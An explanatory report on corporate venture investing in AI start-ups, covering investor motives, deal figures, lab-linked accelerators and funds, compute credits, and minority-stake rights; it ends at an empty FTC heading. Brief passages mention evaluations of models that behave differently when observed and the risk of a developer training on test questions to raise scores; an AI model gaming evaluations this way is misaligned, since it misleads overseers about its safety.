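# Corporate venture investing and its influence on outside AI research

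## Why large firms invest in start-ups, and which outside AI research is concerned

Corporate venture capital (CVC) is investment by an established company in start-ups, usually for a minority stake (less than half of the shares, without outright control). The investor hopes for both a financial return and a benefit to its main business, such as early knowledge of a new technology. *Corporate Venturing* (Siota, Alunni and colleagues, 2020), a report for the European Commission, dates the practice to 1914, when the chemical company DuPont invested in General Motors. The report groups CVC with other ways in which big companies work with small ones, including accelerators (fixed-term programmes that give a group of start-ups advice, contacts and sometimes money), incubators (which host or help create companies at the earliest stage) and acquisitions.

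Large technology firms and frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models) now invest in small companies that test, explain or protect those models. This adds a complication to corporate venture investing in AI, because the investor may own part of a company that evaluates its products.

### How a corporate investor differs from a venture fund

Pension funds, endowments and wealthy families commit money to an ordinary venture fund for ten years or so, and the fund's managers decide which start-ups receive it. According to a primer by the law firm Cooley, the managers classically earn a yearly fee of 2% to 2.5% of the committed money, plus 20% of the profits, called "carried interest". In a 2008 report, NIST, the US standards agency, described financial return as the independent fund's sole objective.

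Companies with venture programmes invest their own money, often without creating a fund in the legal sense. Cooley notes that an announced "$500 million fund" is frequently an internal budget, which a new finance chief can cancel. Some companies set up a separate fund with themselves as the only investor, as BMW did in 2016 after about five years of investing directly.

The parent company's executives usually take part in investment decisions. They may sit on the committee that approves each investment, or the deal may need the same approvals as a new factory. Other companies let the venture team invest up to a set limit on its own. These teams have no standard place in the hierarchy. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Steer Clear of Corporate Venture Capital Pitfalls* counts more than a dozen kinds of boss, including the finance chief, the head of strategy and the general counsel.

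Corporate venture units often have trouble with pay. Surveys cited by Cooley found that only about a third offer any form of carried interest, which is a share of investment profits. Many of the rest pay a salary and a bonus. Carried interest has no ceiling, so a successful investment manager could earn more than the chief executive, and many companies will not accept that. A common compromise is "synthetic carry", a bonus that imitates a share of profits but that the company can cap or claw back. Where the company relies on its staff's personal networks to find deals, good people tend to leave for venture firms that offer actual carried interest.

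Success is also harder to define, because a unit with poor returns can always point to the partnerships it made or the technology it learned about. This ambiguity does not seem to protect units for long. Research summarised by Cooley found that their median lifespan was around four years, and that nearly half of the programmes actively invested for three years or less. In early 2025 a major semiconductor company announced that it would spin off its venture arm, then reversed the decision within months under a new chief executive. An investor may well lose interest before a start-up finishes research that takes six or seven years.

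### Four motives

The simplest motive is financial return. For example, a telephone company might buy 3% of a food-delivery start-up it will never do business with, then sell the shares when the start-up goes public. The OECD, a research body of mostly rich countries, suggests that this motive has grown among large digital companies over the past decade, as record profits left them with money to invest. It offers this only as a possible interpretation of its data on start-ups.

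Companies also invest to learn. A carmaker worried about a new battery chemistry can buy a small stake in the laboratory spin-off developing it and hear about progress and setbacks years before the battery affects car sales. Siota and colleagues describe the broad aim of CVC as awareness of new technologies, including early warning of changes that could make the investor's own methods obsolete.

A firm may also invest to build demand for its own products. If a chipmaker funds a software company whose programs need many of its chips, each new customer for the software brings orders for chips, and the chipmaker may profit even if its shares in the software company never rise. The software is a complement, a product that makes the investor's own product more valuable. A method that let customers manage with half as many chips would be a substitute. The chipmaker would have less reason to help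 it grow, though it might still want to watch it or buy it. The OECD describes investment in complements as a significant and growing part of CVC.

The last motive is to assess possible acquisitions early. A bank might buy 5% of a fraud-detection start-up, use its software for two years, get to know the team, and then decide whether to bid for the whole company. The bank would know more than a rival bidder who starts from the published accounts.

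These aims overlap in almost every programme. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Resolving Muddled Objectives in Corporate Venture Capital* placed 59 of the most active units on strategic and financial scales for 2017 to 2024, and argued that a mismatch between a unit's aims and its parent's expectations is likely to be fatal. Strategic and financial aims need not conflict. Cooley cites work by economists Paul Gompers and Josh Lerner, who found that corporate investments did at least as well as those of independent funds when the start-up's business genuinely overlapped with the parent's. The overlap in aims makes it hard for outsiders to tell why a firm invested. A frontier developer that buys shares in a research company might want the profit, the method, the staff, or all of them, and its press release will rarely make clear which.

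### Evaluation, interpretability and AI security

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. An evaluation company might test whether a model can help an amateur break into a computer network, or whether it behaves differently when it seems to be observed. The company may sell a report of the results, the test itself, or the time of specialists who try to make the model misbehave. Its customers include developers preparing to release a model, government bodies, and businesses deciding which model to use.

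Interpretability is research that explains a model's behaviour from its internal computations. A modern model consists of billions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand, so reading its program code reveals very little about why it gave a particular answer. Interpretability companies sell software and research contracts that aim to explain such answers and help correct them, for instance by finding the internal pattern behind a recurring false answer and weakening it. Their buyers are mostly organisations that train or adapt models. The work requires access to a model's internals, which frontier developers generally keep private for their best systems. An outside company can study openly published models freely, but it needs the developer's permission to study private ones.

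AI security involves protecting AI systems from attack, theft and misuse, and includes testing them for weaknesses. A typical product blocks malicious instructions hidden in a web page, or controls which files an AI agent (a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks by itself) may open. Any business that uses AI is a possible customer, so a security company can usually do without any single developer's business. An evaluation company that specialises in the most capable models has far fewer possible customers, because only a few companies make those models.

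Suppose a developer is about to release a model and hires an evaluation company to test it, and the developer's venture arm owns 5% of that company. The developer is then the company's customer, its part-owner and the subject of its test. Each role is ordinary by itself, since manufacturers routinely pay for safety tests and customers often invest in suppliers. Together, they give the developer two sources of financial influence over a company whose findings could delay the release or embarrass the developer in public. If the company also tests a competitor's model, the developer owns part of a business that holds a rival's secrets. These ties create a conflict of interest, a situation in which a financial or other tie could bias a judgement that others rely on, whether or not it does.

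### What counts as influence

"Influence" is a loose word, and almost any investment could qualify. It becomes possible to check once it is split into four forms.

Selection is the choice of which work to fund. Researchers can detect it by comparing the companies an investor backed with similar companies it passed over. Redirection is a change in a start-up's work because of the investment. Young companies change course often, so a change after an investment is weak evidence unless similar start-ups with other investors did not make the same change. Private access means that the investor sees results before outsiders do, or sees results that outsiders never see. Evidence for it includes contracts, board seats and any fall in what the company publishes. Absorption is the purchase of the whole company, which gives the investor its staff and methods. The purchase is usually public, but researchers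 still need to check whether other customers keep the service and whether the research is still published.

Selection and redirection are easy to confuse. An investor that picks only start-ups whose plans already suit it will have a portfolio of convenient research without having changed a single project. Influence also doesn't have to be harmful. If a developer pays for safety research that nobody else would have funded, that is selection, and the public may be better off. The rest of this report uses these four forms to interpret each piece of evidence, from large patent studies to single funding rounds.

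### The size of the market

More than 3,000 companies worldwide actively invest in start-ups, according to industry counts that Cooley cites, but a small group does most of the investing. The OECD tracked 240 programmes belonging to 116 large corporations in North America and Europe, and estimates that these make up about 80% of all corporate venture capital activity.

The number of deals and their value have moved in opposite directions. The clearest figures are for the United States, from Stanford, Zheng and Gao (2026) in *Venture Monitor*, a quarterly survey by the data company PitchBook and the National Venture Capital Association.

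| Period | US funding rounds with a corporate investor | Total value of those rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 4,295 | $176.0 billion |
| 2024 | 2,785 | $121.2 billion |
| 2025 | 2,606 | $189.7 billion |
| First half of 2026 | 1,072 | $330.1 billion |

In the first half of 2026, corporate investors joined 21.1% of the rounds whose investors PitchBook could identify, the lowest share in ten years, but the rounds they joined accounted for 82.6% of the money. The average round with a corporate investor was about $308 million, up from $41 million in 2021. Stanford and colleagues think many companies are keeping their cash to cover the rising cost of AI.

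The dollar figures cover whole rounds. If a chipmaker contributes $50 million to a $1 billion round, the full $1 billion enters the total, so the $330.1 billion is far more than corporations themselves spent. The same caution applies to worldwide figures. Aranca's *Quarterly Spotlight Corporate Venture Capital Deal Analysis* (2026) reports 1,236 corporate venture deals in the first quarter of 2026, down from 1,505 a year earlier, while the capital involved rose to about $220 billion. For the second quarter, Aranca's *Quarterly Spotlight CVC Deal Analysis Q2 2026* (2026) gives $115.7 billion and attributes the high level largely to one $65 billion round for Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. That round included many non-corporate investors, and Stanford and colleagues point out that $15 billion of it was an earlier commitment.

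AI accounts for most of the growth. NVCA (2026) put AI's share of US venture money at 65.4% in 2025, and in the first half of 2026 it reached 86%, or $355.9 billion. Rounds that included corporate investors made up 68% of the value of AI deals in 2025, according to Bain & Company.

A few developers received much of this. OpenAI raised $132 billion and Anthropic $95 billion in the first nine months of 2026, together about a third of all venture investment in the world, according to Коммерсантъ's *Мировой венчур пошел на рекорд* (2026), a Russian newspaper report on data from the research firm CB Insights. The largest deals pulled the worldwide average up to $49.8 million, while the median was only $3.4 million. Amazon and Google hold large stakes in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI. In those deals the frontier developer receives the corporate money, and the investors also sell it computing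 power, so they have a clear motive to build demand by investing.

Small stakes in research start-ups are a separate kind of investment, and the investor may now be a frontier AI developer. The best count of deals is for AI security. Help Net Security's *AI security took more than one in three cybersecurity seed funding deals* (2026) draws on an analysis by the investment firm DataTribe of US seed rounds, the first substantial money that a start-up raises. AI security companies took more than a third of the cybersecurity deals in the third quarter of 2026, while the total number of cybersecurity seed deals slipped for the second quarter running. Most of these AI security companies were working on ways to secure AI agents. The figures include every kind of investor. For evaluation and interpretability companies, the evidence consists of individual deals.

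The median US Series A round, the one that normally follows seed, was $17.4 million in the first three quarters of 2026, so Anthropic's $65 billion would have paid for about 3,700 of them. Corporate investment in evaluation companies could double or stop without visibly changing the market totals.

The number of deals is a better guide for small research companies, and it suggests that corporate money has become scarcer at their stage. Axios (2025) reported a retreat by US corporate investors from early-stage start-ups in the second quarter of 2025. According to Stanford and colleagues, corporations and other non-traditional investors, such as hedge funds, joined 16.7% of the earliest rounds in the first half of 2026, compared with 51.2% of rounds for the most mature start-ups. However, PitchBook excludes money that start-ups receive as part of an accelerator programme, so these counts leave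 out some of the earliest corporate support.

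## How accelerators, incubators and lab-run funds reach companies early

That early support can cost the sponsor very little. IESE Business School and Opinno's *Open Innovation*, a 2018 study of 44 large companies, found that a corporate accelerator took an average of nine months and €125,000 to set up. A venture fund needed a budget of about €9 million, which companies invested roughly €300,000 at a time. AI developers and cloud companies have a further advantage as sponsors because they can offer credits instead of cash. Credits let a start-up use the sponsor's models or computers for free, up to a stated value. Most AI start-ups would otherwise have to buy this access.

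### From application to first investment

An application may disclose almost nothing. According to VentureBeat, founders applying to Converge 2, an accelerator the OpenAI Startup Fund ran in 2024, sent their names, a one-line company description, links to their social profiles and a 30-second video.

Founders disclose more in the later stages of an application. The Anthology Fund, which the venture firm Menlo Ventures runs with Anthropic, takes applications year-round and promises an answer within two weeks. According to Menlo Ventures' page for the fund, *Powering AI Innovation*, promising founders then meet the team and go through due diligence, in which an investor checks a company's claims before committing money. At this point, an interpretability start-up might have to explain an unpublished method or show which customers are trying it.

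Sponsors reject most applicants but still learn from them. In three example programmes described by IESE Business School and Opinno, companies accepted between 9% and 21% of candidates. If several applicants independently propose the same kind of test for AI agents, the sponsor learns that a market may be forming before any of them has a product.

Accepted founders usually get credits, and some get to use models before the public does. Early access is especially useful to an evaluation company, which can prepare its tests before a launch. But the developer decides who gets early access and for how long, so a company that builds its service around it needs to stay on good terms with the developer.

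Mentors and founders learn from each other. When a founder asks an engineer why a model keeps failing at a task, the founder learns something about the model, and the engineer learns what the founder is building and where the work is stuck. According to OpenAI (2026), its five-week OpenAI Grove programme offers weekly office hours and mentoring from the company's technical leaders to people who do not yet have a business idea.

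The first investment can come at the start of a programme or after it. Each Converge 2 company received $1 million for shares as part of the six-week programme, while Grove participants may look for capital afterwards. A sponsor that waits has an advantage over outside investors because it has watched the founders work. It may know how much computing the product uses, how the team handles a failed experiment, and whether the method works on a real model, while an outside investor might have only a slide deck and a published paper.

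Menlo Ventures (2026) credits the Anthology Fund with giving the firm "early access to emerging ideas", and *Menlo Turns 50 and Announces $3B in Fresh Capital* (Menlo Ventures, 2026) calls the fund a "real-time window" into talent and the needs of new companies. Both statements describe Menlo's access. Anthropic's executives also have some private access because they work with Menlo's partners and meet the founders, but it is less clear whether they see applications or due diligence files.

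### The Anthology Fund

Menlo and Anthropic launched the fund in July 2024 with $100 million. All the money came from Menlo, according to Anthropic, which contributes credits, staff time and access to its products and research. The fund invests $100,000 or more in very young companies and negotiates terms case by case.

Companies received $25,000 in Anthropic credits when the fund launched. By mid-2025 they could get $30,000, plus $100,000 in credits from Amazon Web Services, according to Menlo Ventures' *Q2 2025 Update from the Anthology Fund* (2025). Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest shareholders. Founders also attend quarterly technical sessions and two demo days a year with Anthropic's leaders.

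The fund had backed more than 30 companies by August 2025 and more than 60 by June 2026. The Cryptonomist (2026), citing an unnamed source, reports that the fund has invested about $250 million, two and a half times its announced size.

Founders do not have to build on Claude, but in its 2025 update Menlo asks for "some key alignment with Anthropic" and lists companies "with strategic benefit to Anthropic" as one of the fund's three kinds of investment. This is unusually direct evidence that the fund selects companies partly for their alignment with Anthropic.

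Menlo has its own reasons to care about that benefit. It led one of Anthropic's funding rounds in 2024 and has invested in every round since. *Menlo-Anteil an Anthropic ist laut Reuters 20 Mrd. Dollar wert* (Seyfferth, 2026), a German report on Reuters' findings, puts Menlo's stake at about 1.5% of Anthropic, worth more than $20 billion. If that stake rose in value by just 1.25%, Menlo would gain $250 million, as much as the Anthology Fund has reportedly invested in all its companies together. Menlo could therefore profit from backing a start-up that helps Anthropic even if the start-up fails. This means an independent venture firm can have motives close to those of a corporate investor, though it doesn't prove that Menlo chooses companies for their benefit to Anthropic.

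The fund planned from the beginning to support safety work. "Trust and safety tooling" is one of its five areas, and the interpretability company Goodfire was among its first investments. In May 2026, the network equipment company Cisco announced that it intended to buy another portfolio company, Astrix Security. Microsoft had already bought Fintool, a financial analysis company, and the coding company Cursor had bought Graphite, which makes developer tools. Anthropic, the fund's partner, was not among the three buyers, so these early exits don't suggest that the fund serves mainly to find acquisitions for Anthropic.

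### Who owned the OpenAI Startup Fund

In a venture fund, limited partners supply the money and a general partner controls the fund. In an ordinary corporate fund, the company or one of its subsidiaries fills both roles.

OpenAI's fund began in 2021 with $100 million from Microsoft and other investors, according to Clark's *OpenAI Dangles Perks and Early Access to Win Investments in AI Startups*. NDTV gives a later figure of $175 million and notes that OpenAI itself was not an investor. OpenAI marketed the fund much like a corporate venture arm, but Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, raised the money, made investment decisions and legally owned the fund.

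That arrangement split ownership, profit and strategic benefit among different parties. Altman had legal control of the fund but, according to OpenAI, no financial interest in it. Any profit on the shares would go mainly to the outside investors. OpenAI could benefit in other ways, for example if the start-ups became customers for its models. A founder who accepted money from the OpenAI fund was dealing with all of these parties, whose interests could differ. Microsoft, for instance, would have liked the start-up to use its cloud.

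On 29 March 2024 the fund filed papers with the US Securities and Exchange Commission that removed Altman as owner, according to Reuters' *OpenAI removes Sam Altman's ownership of its Startup Fund* (2024). Control passed to Ian Hathaway, a partner at the fund since 2021. Quartz reported that OpenAI had told the news site Axios the original structure was temporary. By then the fund had more than $325 million in gross assets, according to The Decoder.

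OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, and he returned five days later (Fan and Nguyen, 2025, *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*). During those days he still legally owned the fund that carried OpenAI's name, so the risk in the old arrangement was more than theoretical. The transfer to Hathaway solved that problem, but an individual still controlled the fund, and its money still came from outside OpenAI.

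The fund's best-known investments are in companies that make products using AI. They include Cursor, Ambience Healthcare, the language-learning app Speak, and Harvey, which makes tools for lawyers. None of the four works mainly on evaluation, interpretability or AI security.

### Red Queen Bio and funding for defence

OpenAI has also backed Red Queen Bio, which works to counter biological threats that OpenAI's own models might increase. The company uses AI to design antibody drugs against dangerous pathogens, aiming to shorten the time between identifying a new threat and producing a treatment. OpenAI led its $15 million seed round in late 2025, and by September 2026 the company had raised $36 million in total, according to Under30CEO, a business advice site for founders. The other seed investors were Cerberus Ventures, Fifty Years and Halcyon Futures.

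OpenAI presented the investment as support for defensive tools against biological risks that advanced AI could worsen. The argument is that if a model might help someone create a pathogen, society should also get better at responding to one. OpenAI's choice of this field is an example of selection. Faster drug development may also complement its models, since governments might tolerate more capable AI if they had better defences against its misuse.

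This case raises fewer concerns than an investment in an evaluation company would, because Red Queen Bio doesn't have to judge whether OpenAI's models are dangerous. Its drugs will work or fail in laboratory tests and clinical trials, and OpenAI's safety record does not depend on the result. A conflict could still arise if OpenAI cited the investment as a reason to release a riskier model, because it would then be relying on a defence that it partly owned and that might be years from use.

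### Programmes for founders and the competition in credits

OpenAI's programmes reach people at different stages. Grove takes about 15 participants, some of whom may not have a company. They spend part of the five-week programme at OpenAI's headquarters and can try tools and models before general release. Afterwards they may raise money or take another path "internally or externally to OpenAI", so OpenAI can also use Grove to recruit staff. OpenAI says a separate scheme, OpenAI for Startups, gives credits and technical support to companies whose venture investors are partners of the programme. Founders need one of these investors to get the full benefits.

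Much larger offers followed in 2026. On 20 May, Altman offered each start-up in the current group at Y Combinator, a leading independent accelerator, $2 million in OpenAI tokens for a stake. Tokens are the small units of text that developers use to price model use. About 169 companies were eligible, according to Inc. Russia, so the full offer had a face value of about $338 million. It would cost OpenAI less than that, because the company pays only to run the models, and that cost tends to fall.

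The size of OpenAI's stake would depend on each company's later success, because the parties used an uncapped SAFE, an agreement that turns into shares when investors first put a formal price on the company. The $2 million in tokens would buy roughly 10% of a company priced at $20 million, or about 2% of one priced at $100 million.

Anthropic responded by offering $500,000 in credits, up from $30,000, and asked for no shares, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic are giving away millions in computing power*, which cites a Wall Street Journal investigation. OpenAI then matched the $500,000 and made the rest of its offer optional.

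| Programme | Intake | Main support | Equity taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthology Fund | More than 60 companies by June 2026 | At least $100,000, plus credits | Yes |
| Converge 2 (2024) | 10 to 15 companies | $1 million and six weeks of sessions | Yes |
| OpenAI Grove (2026) | About 15 people | Five weeks of mentoring and early model access | No |
| OpenAI's revised Y Combinator offer | About 200 companies per group | $500,000 in credits, with $1.5 million more available | Only for the extra $1.5 million |
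| Anthropic's Y Combinator offer | About 200 companies per group | $500,000 in credits | No |

The entry on Grove's equity terms comes from Gend's *Join OpenAI Grove for early‑stage company growth*, a company blog, rather than from OpenAI.

Cloud companies used credits to attract start-ups long before AI developers did. Google Cloud offers up to $500,000 in credits, early access to its Gemini models and occasional contact with engineers at Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory. AWS and Microsoft have similar schemes. Y Combinator takes four groups a year, each of about 200 companies, so OpenAI and Anthropic alone could give away $800 million in credits annually, even without the optional deals.

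*OpenAI puts its money where its mouth is* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that OpenAI promised $1 billion in credits to cyber defenders in September 2026, which may also benefit security firms. The sum is four times what the Anthology Fund has reportedly invested, although credits and cash are hard to compare because a start-up can't use credits to pay expenses such as legal fees.

### How credits create dependence

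Credits lower a start-up's costs while they last, and Singh reports in *Why OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are funding startups with AI credits* that some founders have delayed raising money because of them. Problems begin when the credits run out.

An AI start-up has $1.5 million in cash and $500,000 in credits from one developer. Each month it spends $100,000 on salaries and other ordinary costs and uses $40,000 worth of computing.

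| Monthly costs (illustrative) | With credits | After credits run out |
|---|---|---|
| Salaries and other ordinary costs | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Computing at full price | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Computing covered by credits | $40,000 | $0 |
| **Cash spent** | **$100,000** | **$140,000** |

The credits last twelve and a half months. By then the company has $250,000 left, and its monthly spending rises by 40%, so it has less than two months to find new money. Without the credits, it would have run out of cash in less than eleven months. The credits give it about three and a half more months, which could easily decide whether it survives.

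Now suppose another developer would do the same computing for $30,000 a month. To move, the start-up has to rewrite parts of its software, adjust its instructions to the new model and check that everything still works. If two engineers spend two months on this at $15,000 a month each, and running both systems side by side adds $20,000, moving costs $80,000. At a saving of $10,000 a month, the start-up would need eight months to recover that. A company with two months of cash can't wait that long and will probably stay with the more expensive supplier.

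Competition between suppliers can weaken this effect. If the second developer offered $500,000 in fresh credits, the start-up would save $40,000 a month and recover its moving costs in two months. One founder told the Wall Street Journal that he had received competing offers that in some combinations were worth more than $3 million, about as much as an average US seed round. Start-ups with that much choice can bargain, but a company outside a famous accelerator may have only one offer. Companies are also in a better position if they keep their software easy to move.

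A start-up that uses Claude to write legal contracts can switch to another model, but an evaluation company that tests Claude cannot. If it relies on Anthropic's credits to run those tests, Anthropic can make its work much more expensive by not renewing them. A customer that wants an independent test could avoid this by paying for the computing itself.

The supplier may also learn from how a start-up uses its models. The investor Jason Calacanis warned that OpenAI could in theory use such data to copy a young company's product. His warning is not evidence that OpenAI has done so. For evaluators, the worry would be that a developer sees the test questions and trains a model on them, which would raise the model's score without making it safer. Whether a developer can keep or read this data depends on the contract and the technical set-up.

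### Later funding and the problem of selection

Menlo claims in *Q3 2025 Anthology Fund Update* (Das, 2025) that the fund's companies go on to later funding rounds at nearly two to three times the rate of "other companies" over the same period. Das is a partner at Menlo, and the update does not identify the companies used for comparison.

Better selection could account for the whole difference. If 15% of all young AI companies reached their next round within a year, and Menlo's partners could pick companies with a 40% chance, their companies would succeed 2.7 times as often even if the credits and mentoring had no effect. The success rate also partly depends on Menlo's own later decisions, because when it starts with a small investment, it usually aims to lead the next round. For example, Menlo led the round in which Goodfire became the first company to "graduate" from the fund to a full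 Series A.

A fairer test would compare companies that barely got in with companies that barely missed out. The two groups should have had similar prospects, so a later gap in funding or survival would more likely come from the programme. The fund would need to score its applicants and track those it rejected. It could also fill the last few places at random from equally good candidates.

The same difficulty affects evidence about how well start-ups fit their sponsors. In the three examples from IESE Business School and Opinno, the companies integrated between 3% and 13% of all candidates into their business, or between a fifth and about three-fifths of those they had accepted. The higher figure could mean that a programme taught start-ups to meet the sponsor's needs, or that the sponsor had picked start-ups that already met them. To tell these apart, researchers would need to know what each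 start-up was already planning before it applied.

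## What rights and information a minority stake gives the investor

A start-up that takes only credits and mentoring can usually leave when the programme ends. If it sells shares, it also signs contracts that can bind it for as long as the investor remains a shareholder. The contract terms often matter more than the size of the stake. Two AI developers might each own 5% of an evaluation company, but one receives annual accounts while the other attends every board meeting and can match any takeover bid.

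Fan (2018), in *Catching Disruption*, lists five main documents in a US venture deal. The certificate of incorporation, the company's charter, sets out the rights of each class of shares. The stock purchase agreement covers the sale of shares, and the investors' rights agreement covers matters such as financial reports. The voting agreement sets out who chooses the directors, and a fifth document restricts the resale of founders' shares. Citing the law professor Ronald Gilson, Fan writes that venture funds typically have more control than their share of the equity would suggest. A corporate investor can add a side letter (a private agreement with the start-up) or a commercial contract to buy or license the start-up's product.

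### Board seats and observer seats

A director votes on the company's largest decisions. Under the law of Delaware, where many US start-ups register, the board manages the company or directs those who do. The law firm Morgan Lewis notes that major steps such as raising capital or selling the company need the board's approval first. One director out of five cannot force a decision but reads the same papers as the other four and can question the chief executive about them.

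Directors also have fiduciary duties, which require them to act in the interests of the company and its shareholders as a whole, even if another firm put them on the board. Suppose a vice-president of an AI developer is a director of an evaluation company, and the board has to decide whether to publish a critical report on that developer's model. Her duty is to the evaluation company but the developer pays her salary, so she would normally leave the room for that discussion, though she would still know it was taking place.

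A board observer attends meetings and sees board papers but cannot vote. This suits an investor that mainly wants to learn, because the observer hears about delays, new customers and possible buyers at the same time as the directors. The start-up can ask for a clause that lets it exclude the observer from discussions that involve the investor. Without one, a company that evaluates AI models might discuss an unreleased model from one of the investor's rivals in front of the observer.

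The best evidence on which rights corporate investors want comes from *Organizational Structure and Decision-Making in Corporate Venture Capital* (Strebulaev and Wang, 2021), a Stanford study based on interviews with senior staff at 74 CVC units, 78% of those active in the S&P 500. *Dancing with the Giants*, a 2024 paper by Daisy Wang (a different Wang), reports that most interviewees in the 2021 study preferred to have either a board seat or an observer seat.

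It is less clear how often corporate investors get a board seat. SVB's *State of CVC Reports 2021* (2021), an industry survey, found that 70% of them were able to take active board seats. But according to slides by the law firm Orrick, the typical corporate deal doesn't include a right to one. Both can be true, since an investor that is able to take seats may do so in only a few of its deals. Orrick adds that start-ups have a reason to refuse, because other corporate partners, investors and possible buyers may lose interest in a company if one of their competitors sits on its board and can see its confidential information.

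Corporate investors' representatives also have less contact with start-ups than independent venture investors do. *Corporate Venture Capital* (Strebulaev, 2022), a set of slides on the same 74 units, reports that 29% of corporate investors dealt with their portfolio companies at least once a week, compared with 61% of independent ones. The corporate investors had spent an average of six years at their unit, compared with eight years for independent investors. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, this turnover makes a unit a less credible partner, especially if it has negotiated a board position. A founder who agrees to a board seat because she trusts a particular person may find that someone she doesn't know holds it two years later.

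### Information rights

Investors without a board seat can still receive regular financial statements, and often the yearly budget, through information rights. Start-ups commonly reserve these rights for investors who hold more than a set number of shares. Morgan Lewis recommends that corporate investors put a separate information right in a side letter, so that they keep their access if their holding falls below the threshold or the other parties later rewrite the main agreement. One reason is that a listed company may need the start-up's figures for its own accounts and regulatory filings.

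Financial figures can reveal a company's plans and those of its customers. If an evaluation company's accounts list revenue by customer, an investor might see that a rival developer's spending on tests had tripled in one quarter and guess that a launch was near. The budget could show that the evaluation company planned to hire five specialists in biological risks. The company could protect its customers by reporting revenue as a single total.

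The executives on the parent's investment committee may learn whatever the venture team learns. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East describes interviews with the leaders of 164 corporate units around the world. The finance chief sits on 57% of their committees, the chief executive on 43% and a representative of a business unit on 35%. Six in ten committees have no member from the venture team. The article counts exposure to outside innovations as a benefit for the executives. But the head of a competing product line might read about the start-up's plans even if the committee then rejects the investment.

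These figures show that founders can't assume the venture arm is a separate organisation, though they don't show that executives pass start-ups' secrets to their engineers. A founder could ask for a confidentiality agreement that names the people allowed to see her company's papers and bars them from working on competing products.

### Consent rights and exclusivity

Consent rights let investors block certain actions. Chambers' *Venture Capital 2025* (2025), a legal guide, lists the actions that usually need special approval from shareholders: mergers and sales of major assets, closing the company, issuing shares that rank equal to or above the existing ones, harmful changes to the charter, and dividends. The law firm Varnum adds that corporate investors often seek a veto over new debt as well. Neither source lists scientific decisions, so an investor with only the standard rights could stop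 an interpretability company from merging with a competitor but not from publishing a paper.

Investors normally hold preferred shares, which have rights that the common shares of founders and employees lack. Preferred shareholders often vote as a group, so the power of a stake depends on its share of the preferred stock. Suppose outside investors own 40% of a start-up, including 5% owned by a corporate investor. If a decision needs the consent of a majority of the preferred shares, the corporate investor has one-eighth of the votes and cannot decide the outcome alone. In a younger company where its 5% is the only outside investment, it has all of the votes.

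This may be one reason corporate investors like to invest alone. Wang studied 244,091 deals involving 62,065 start-ups and found that corporate investors were 6% more likely than the average investor to be the only one in a deal. When they were, they paid a valuation 4.91% higher than in other deals in the same company and the same round. Wang suggests that founders may want compensation for the conflicts they expect, and that a sole investor has more freedom to negotiate special rights.

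If the higher valuation is the price of those rights, corporate investors pay little for them. A start-up worth $50 million before it raises $5 million sells about 9.1% of its shares. At a valuation 4.91% higher, it would sell 8.7%, leaving the founders and earlier investors with an extra 0.4% of the company, worth a little over $200,000. However, the comparison can't show how much of the difference pays for contract rights, because corporate investors might pay more for other reasons, such as being eager to work with the start-up.

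Fan notes that an investor that leads an early round, or holds a large part of one, will typically also have a vote on the start-up's later funding. An AI developer with this vote could delay an investment by a competing developer, and could do so by questioning the price instead of openly objecting to the competitor.

Exclusivity usually comes through a commercial agreement. The start-up might promise to license a method only to the investor, or not to work with the investor's competitors. Varnum advises start-ups to limit such promises to a narrow field and a fixed period, and to make them depend on the investor's performance. For example, an evaluation company might give a developer sole use of a new hacking test for six months, provided the developer pays for at least 20 tests. Even this limited deal would deprive the public of useful information, because nobody could use the test during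 that time to compare the developer's model with its competitors' models.

### First notice and first refusal

A right of first notice obliges the start-up to tell the investor about a takeover bid in time for the investor to make its own, but the start-up can still choose the other bidder. A right of first refusal is stronger because it lets the investor buy the start-up by matching the terms of an outside offer before the start-up can accept it.

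Most venture deals include another right with the same name. Founders who want to sell their own shares typically have to offer them first to the company, the preferred shareholders, or both (Bennett, Dorsey and colleagues, 2025, *Venture Capital 2025*). This right mostly controls who becomes a shareholder, and it does not give an investor first claim on the whole business.

About half of the managers in the Strebulaev and Wang survey required a right of first notice, and 12% required a right of first refusal over takeovers, according to Wang's summary of the results. That would be about 37 and nine units if all 74 answered. Managers were reporting what they ask for, so the share of start-ups that grant these rights could be lower. An investor has to pay the full price to use a right of first refusal, although Wang describes it as a veto. The right can also protect the investor by discouraging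 outsiders from bidding at all.

Suppose an outside bidder must spend $2 million on due diligence before it can make an offer. It expects to gain $10 million if it wins, not counting that cost, and it thinks the insider will match its offer 85% of the time. It therefore has a 15% chance of winning:

0.15 × $10 million − $2 million = −$0.5 million

The bidder expects to lose half a million dollars, so it should not make an offer, even though the purchase itself would be profitable. The bidder would break even if the insider matched its offer 80% of the time.

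The bidder's true expected loss is probably larger, because the insider knows the start-up better than the bidder does. The insider will match a low bid and let the bidder win mainly when the price is too high. If the companies the insider declines to buy bring the bidder an average gain of only $2 million, the bidder's expected loss grows to $1.7 million.

| Situation (illustrative) | Chance that the bidder wins | Gain if it wins, before costs | Expected result |
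|---|---|---|---|
| No right of first refusal, one equal competitor | 50% | $10 million | +$3.0 million |
| The insider matches 80% of the time | 20% | $10 million | $0 |
| The insider matches 85% of the time | 15% | $10 million | −$0.5 million |
| The insider matches 85% and declines mainly overpriced deals | 15% | $2 million | −$1.7 million |
| The insider matches 85%, but the bidder gets its $2 million back if it loses | 15% | $10 million | +$1.2 million |

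The founders can lose a lot of money even if the insider never uses its right. Say a start-up is worth $50 million to the insider and $45 million to an outsider, and its owners won't sell for less than $30 million. The insider has to pay about $45 million if the outsider bids, but might get the company for $31 million if the outsider stays away. A promise to refund the losing bidder's costs, as in the last row of the table, could therefore be a good bargain for the founders.

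Both rights also give the investor information. If an AI developer has a right of first notice over an interpretability company, and a competitor makes an offer for the company, the developer may learn which method the competitor wants and roughly what it would pay. The developer can use that knowledge even if it decides not to bid.

### The FTC study of Microsoft, Amazon and Google

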